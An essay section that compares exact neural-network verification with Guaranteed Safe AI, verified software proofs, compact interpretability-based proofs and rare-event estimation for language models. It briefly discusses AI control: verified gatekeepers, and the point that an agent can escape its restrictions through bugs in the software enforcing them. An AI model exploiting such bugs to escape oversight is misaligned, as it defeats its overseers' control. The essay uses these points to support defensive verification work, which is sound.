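Exact verification competes with other research for people and money. A proof about a small network may be worth its computing time, but the people who wrote the specification and built the verifier might have done more for the safety of advanced AI by working on something else. Some alternatives prove different things about different objects, and others give up proof to apply more widely.

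### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the most ambitious proposal. They argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in very capable AI, and that its developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee. Their co-authors include Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex. The guarantee rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
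- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

An exact verifier could prove that a network controlling an insulin pump never orders more than two units an hour. That dose may be harmless after a meal but dangerous for a patient who hasn't eaten. The patient needs a guarantee that blood sugar never falls too low, which requires equations for how the body responds to insulin and food. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as verifying the relation between inputs and outcomes, rather than between inputs and outputs.

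The closed-loop proofs about aircraft and quadrotors already work this way, using equations of motion as the world model. Guaranteed Safe AI would extend the approach to much less predictable settings. Its examples range from translating C programs into another programming language to medical diagnosis, where the world model would describe the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0 (no guarantee) to level 10 (a guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read). Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that failure is impossible counts as one. An exact network verifier presumably reaches this level for every property it proves. But they grade specifications separately, from 0 to 7, and local robustness would rank at about 3 because it is a limited property that is fairly easy to write down.

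Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require verifying a neural network. If a frontier model proposes a plan, the verifier can check the plan without analyzing the model's weights. Exact verification of networks is therefore one possible tool within the framework, useful mainly when a network makes decisions too quickly to check each one.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers claim too much for formal verification. He also says that he likes it and wants to keep it as one approach among several.

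He considers model weights intractable to verify, since even a small language model has billions of parameters. He also dismisses proofs that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. He is right that size is an obstacle to exact verification. His objection to the arithmetic goes too far, because rounding rarely matters when a proof has a comfortable margin, unless someone designed the network to exploit rounding errors. Neither objection rules out a scheme that checks the model's plans instead of its weights.

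Hatfield-Dodds's argument about the world model is harder to answer. A proof of safety is only as reliable as the model of the world it assumes, so someone still has to show that this model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. He cites a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require proof that DNA from synthesis machines is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

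Andrew Dickson made a similar case in 2024. He noted that a leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need data about the simulation's starting state. Google researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

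Some of this criticism addresses a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. They suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and comparing an order with a list of known sequences is an ordinary programming task. But such a list leaves out new pathogens, which may be the ones that worry people most.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a world model down, but it doesn't make the resulting guarantee strong. They give a formula that shows how weak it can become. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps supports a probability of at least

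(1 − ε)^n

that the system stays safe in reality. Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and an AI agent takes one action per second. After 10,000 actions, which take less than three hours, the formula guarantees only 37%. Keeping it at 99.9% for a year would require ε to be about three in 100 billion. Engineers might achieve that for a program with a few well-defined commands, but hardly for conversations with people.

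Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, which avoids predicting anyone's choices. But almost no useful text would pass if the set included a reader who follows every instruction, and excluding such readers would mean the proof no longer protects them.

Their boldest reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to model the world accurately, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But this doesn't show that a model accurate enough for a guarantee is possible. A verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose, including those whose consequences nobody can predict, while an AI trying to cause harm needs only one plan that works and can choose one whose consequences are easy to predict.

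### What Omohundro's reply defends

Dickson also warned that proofs about software often cover a small part of the risk. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cited an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. He added that customers who receive a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them, let alone a chatbot they use over the internet.

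Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need to analyse arbitrary ones. Civil engineers, for example, follow design rules based on experiments rather than deriving a bridge's behaviour from particle physics, and anyone could check a formal proof that a design complies with those rules. He also argued that physicists know the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena, so a complete formal description of the world is possible in principle.

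The argument from design seems right, and it explains why proofs have worked for operating systems. The argument from physics is much weaker, because knowing the laws of physics doesn't mean we can compute their consequences. For example, nobody can use particle physics to work out how a person will respond to a persuasive message.

Omohundro said his aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. He wants AI systems to propose code, hardware designs and actions with proofs that a small trusted program would check. This is a reasonable plan, but it would verify what the AI proposes, not the AI itself. Developers train frontier models to perform well and don't design them to be easy to verify, so his best argument does not apply to them.

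Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified tools, but says they cannot replace work on the safety of general AI. He argues that machine learning will keep outperforming hand-written software at some tasks, so someone will still need to deal with its risks there. He also argues that restricting AI to being a tool is unstable, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Both points are convincing, although verified software would still limit the damage that such an agent could do.

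Events since 2024 have partly supported each side. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and it now does. Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs but doubted that it would supply the models and specifications in time, and these remain the hard part.

### A funder changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this kind of work since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. Part of the plan was to pay a team to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's verification tools. ARIA stopped selecting the team in November 2025, just before the application deadline.

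Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had come to think ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, because he expected general frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought the programme would do more by improving the tools those models use. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of critical systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

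In May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported that ARIA had moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to general tools for modelling and verification. The programme had also given up hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

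The plan still includes neural networks. Ammann lists branch-and-bound among the ways to produce certificates, and wants the tools to handle neural controllers and neural certificates, such as trained Lyapunov functions. ARIA cancelled funding for training AI because others would soon provide the same thing, so its decision was not a judgment against verifying networks. Anyone deciding whether to fund exact verifiers should also ask whether others will soon provide them, particularly since Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck.

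### What else could the effort buy?

Several other lines of research aim at some form of assurance. They differ greatly in what they establish and about what.

| Research | What it establishes | Object so far |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network verification | A property holds for every input in a region | Small trained networks |
| AI-written software proofs | A program never crashes on inputs up to a set size | Ordinary compiled programs |
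| Compact proofs | Average accuracy is at least a certain figure | One-layer transformers trained on a toy task |
| Estimation without samples | The approximate probability of a rare output | Random, untrained networks |
| Rare-event sampling | The approximate probability of a rare output | Trained language models |

### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test uses a small program, called an entry point, to pass the input to the library.

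Claude turned fuzz tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. These guarantees are similar in form to the input-output properties that network verifiers prove.

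*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs that run to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each entry point. A program can check these proofs, which no person will read. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took experts 20 person-years.

A reader still has to trust the statement of each theorem and the model of the computer. The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, whereas most servers use x86 chips. They also don't cover programs that call a library in some other way. The gap between processors is closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux.

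Leip's proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. This helps because code outside a proof can still contain bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a Lean-verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath the program. The proof about zlib was correct but did not cover the runtime.

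As proofs become easier to produce, people have to put more of their effort into deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome a case in which Claude formalised a software toolkit and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They point out that this doesn't show the toolkit is correct, because a checked proof establishes only that the model of the code meets the specification. A specification for "never crashes" is simple, but one for "does what the user wanted" may be as hard to write as a specification for a chatbot.

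These theorems matter for advanced AI, although none is about how an AI model behaves. AI systems are getting better at attacking software, and an agent can escape its restrictions through a bug in the software that enforces them. The verified payment program and the Tether shield depend on such software. Verifying such software looks like a better use of effort than certifying another image classifier, although software companies have strong commercial reasons to pay for the work themselves.

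### Compact proofs from an understanding of the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this understanding to shorten proofs. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal later worked on Anthropic's software proofs.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has a single layer, which combines information from the four positions by attention, a weighted average. They found that increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4, and that the model then mostly copies the numbers with the most weight. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the weight and the three 49s share the rest. If the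 other three numbers are 40s, the 50 gets almost all the weight.

There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running the model on all of them is a complete proof of its accuracy. An intermediate proof uses the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It covers only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other) and allows for the worst effect of everything left out. This leaves at most about 262,000 combinations to check. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation.

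| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

For this small model, the intermediate proof took about four million times fewer operations than the complete one, and the accuracy it guaranteed was less than five percentage points lower. Unlike a local robustness certificate, the proof covers every possible input. But it only guarantees average accuracy, so an attacker might still find inputs on which the model fails.

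The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call noise, the parts of the computation that their explanation leaves out. A proof must cover the worst possible combination of these parts. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each move the output by 1 in either direction. If the directions were random, the total would typically be about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. Exact verifiers handle this by splitting the problem into cases. With compact proofs, researchers have to explain more of the network, which becomes much harder as models grow.

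*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the method, and describes it as useful mainly for grading explanations. An explanation of a model that supports a shorter proof with a tighter bound than another probably describes the mechanism better. Grading explanations this way could help interpretability researchers even if nobody ever obtains a compact proof about a frontier model.

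### Estimating rare failures without proof

If proofs have to assume the worst about noise, an alternative is to treat noise as random and accept an estimate. The Alignment Research Center takes this approach. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how often a network produces an extreme output without running any inputs through it. (MLPs are fully connected feed-forward networks.)

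The method starts with a formula for the distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. It tracks the distribution's cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the means and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure skew, and higher ones describe finer departures from a bell curve.

The later numbers matter even in a small example, such as the sum of the outputs of 100 ReLUs whose inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve. Each output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so the sum has a mean of 39.9 and a variance of 34.1. A bell curve with these values gives a chance of about one in eight million that the sum exceeds 70. The true chance is about one in 570,000, or 14 times as high. The bell curve underestimates it by ignoring the skew in a ReLU's output, which can be large but never negative.

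Wu and colleagues tested the method on random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. They compared it with drawing 5,695 random inputs, which takes about as much computation. Sampling is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695 because it usually finds none. The new method's typical error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that (about one in 570,000). It still beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

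The networks were untrained, however, and their inputs followed a simple formula. Wu and colleagues prove that the error is small on average over random weights, but this doesn't guarantee a small error for any one network. Training creates structure that the method doesn't account for, and a malicious supplier could add more. Wu and colleagues suggest that handling trained networks may require a record of how training selected the weights. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

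If the method can be extended to trained models, it would estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests, which exact verification cannot do. A model that has a billion conversations a day and fails in one out of 100 million will fail about ten times a day, but a test with a million conversations will probably miss the problem. Developers could also train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a disaster that never occurred in training.

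For trained language models, researchers still rely on sampling but direct it towards failures:

- Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, give more of the computing budget to unfinished responses that seem likely to end badly, judging by the model's internal activations.
- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains the model's weights to help estimate a failure's probability, and needs no examples of the failure to begin.
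- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches among activations, because text consists of separate tokens and is harder to search gradually.

These methods work on the models people use, which is a great advantage. But their estimates can be badly wrong if the search misses an important kind of failure. Like BEAVER's bounds, the estimates apply only to the prompt or distribution of prompts that researchers chose.

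Rare-event sampling and software proofs look more useful than further work on exact verifiers if the goal is to reduce risk from frontier models soon. Estimation without samples is more speculative, but it addresses the model's own behaviour. Its commercial value is less obvious, so it may depend more on funders who care about safety. An expert on bounding ReLU networks may still contribute more by continuing than by starting again in another field, but a student choosing a topic doesn't have that reason to work on exact verification.

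### Has exact verification supplied methods for large models?

Exact verification might still be worth the effort if its methods later prove useful on large models, as several arguably have.

The technique that most clearly carries over from exact verification to advanced AI is calculating bounds layer by layer. The α,β-CROWN team extended it from ReLU networks to transformers. But incomplete verifiers need these bounds just as much. Exact verification is distinctive because it keeps searching until it has settled every case, and nobody has done this on the inside of a large language model. The certificates for GPT-2 relied instead on estimates with a safety factor.

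BEAVER comes closer, because it narrows its bounds by searching a tree, but it borrows little that is specific to neural networks. Branch-and-bound came from operations research, where Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published it in 1960. A researcher who had never heard of Reluplex could have developed BEAVER from that work, or from the search methods that language models already use to choose likely sentences.

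Compact proofs draw more on interpretability than on verification. Gross and colleagues present them partly as an answer to existing verification methods, which scale poorly and often prove only local robustness. Both fields allow for the worst case, but any attempt to prove a bound would have to do so.

The Alignment Research Center's estimates have a separate origin. Wu and colleagues trace their approach to research on how uncertainty passes through a network. That research includes formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output, which Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1999, 18 years before Reluplex.

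Neural certificates are a better example of transfer. Control engineers already had Lyapunov functions but needed a way to check a trained one over a whole region, and network verifiers provided it. This contributes to the safety of robots and power grids, but so far it has helped only with small controllers, not with large models.

So the record offers little evidence that work on large models needed exact verification first. It is early to judge, since methods sometimes find their main use decades after they are developed. But AI has made it less valuable to develop methods in advance. If someone eventually needs branch-and-bound for part of a language model, an AI system may be able to adapt it in weeks.

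Experience with false proofs may carry over to large models better than the verification algorithms do. Anyone who offers a proof about a large model will need test cases with known answers, like those in SoundnessBench. These are easiest to construct for small networks, where an exact search can establish the right answer.
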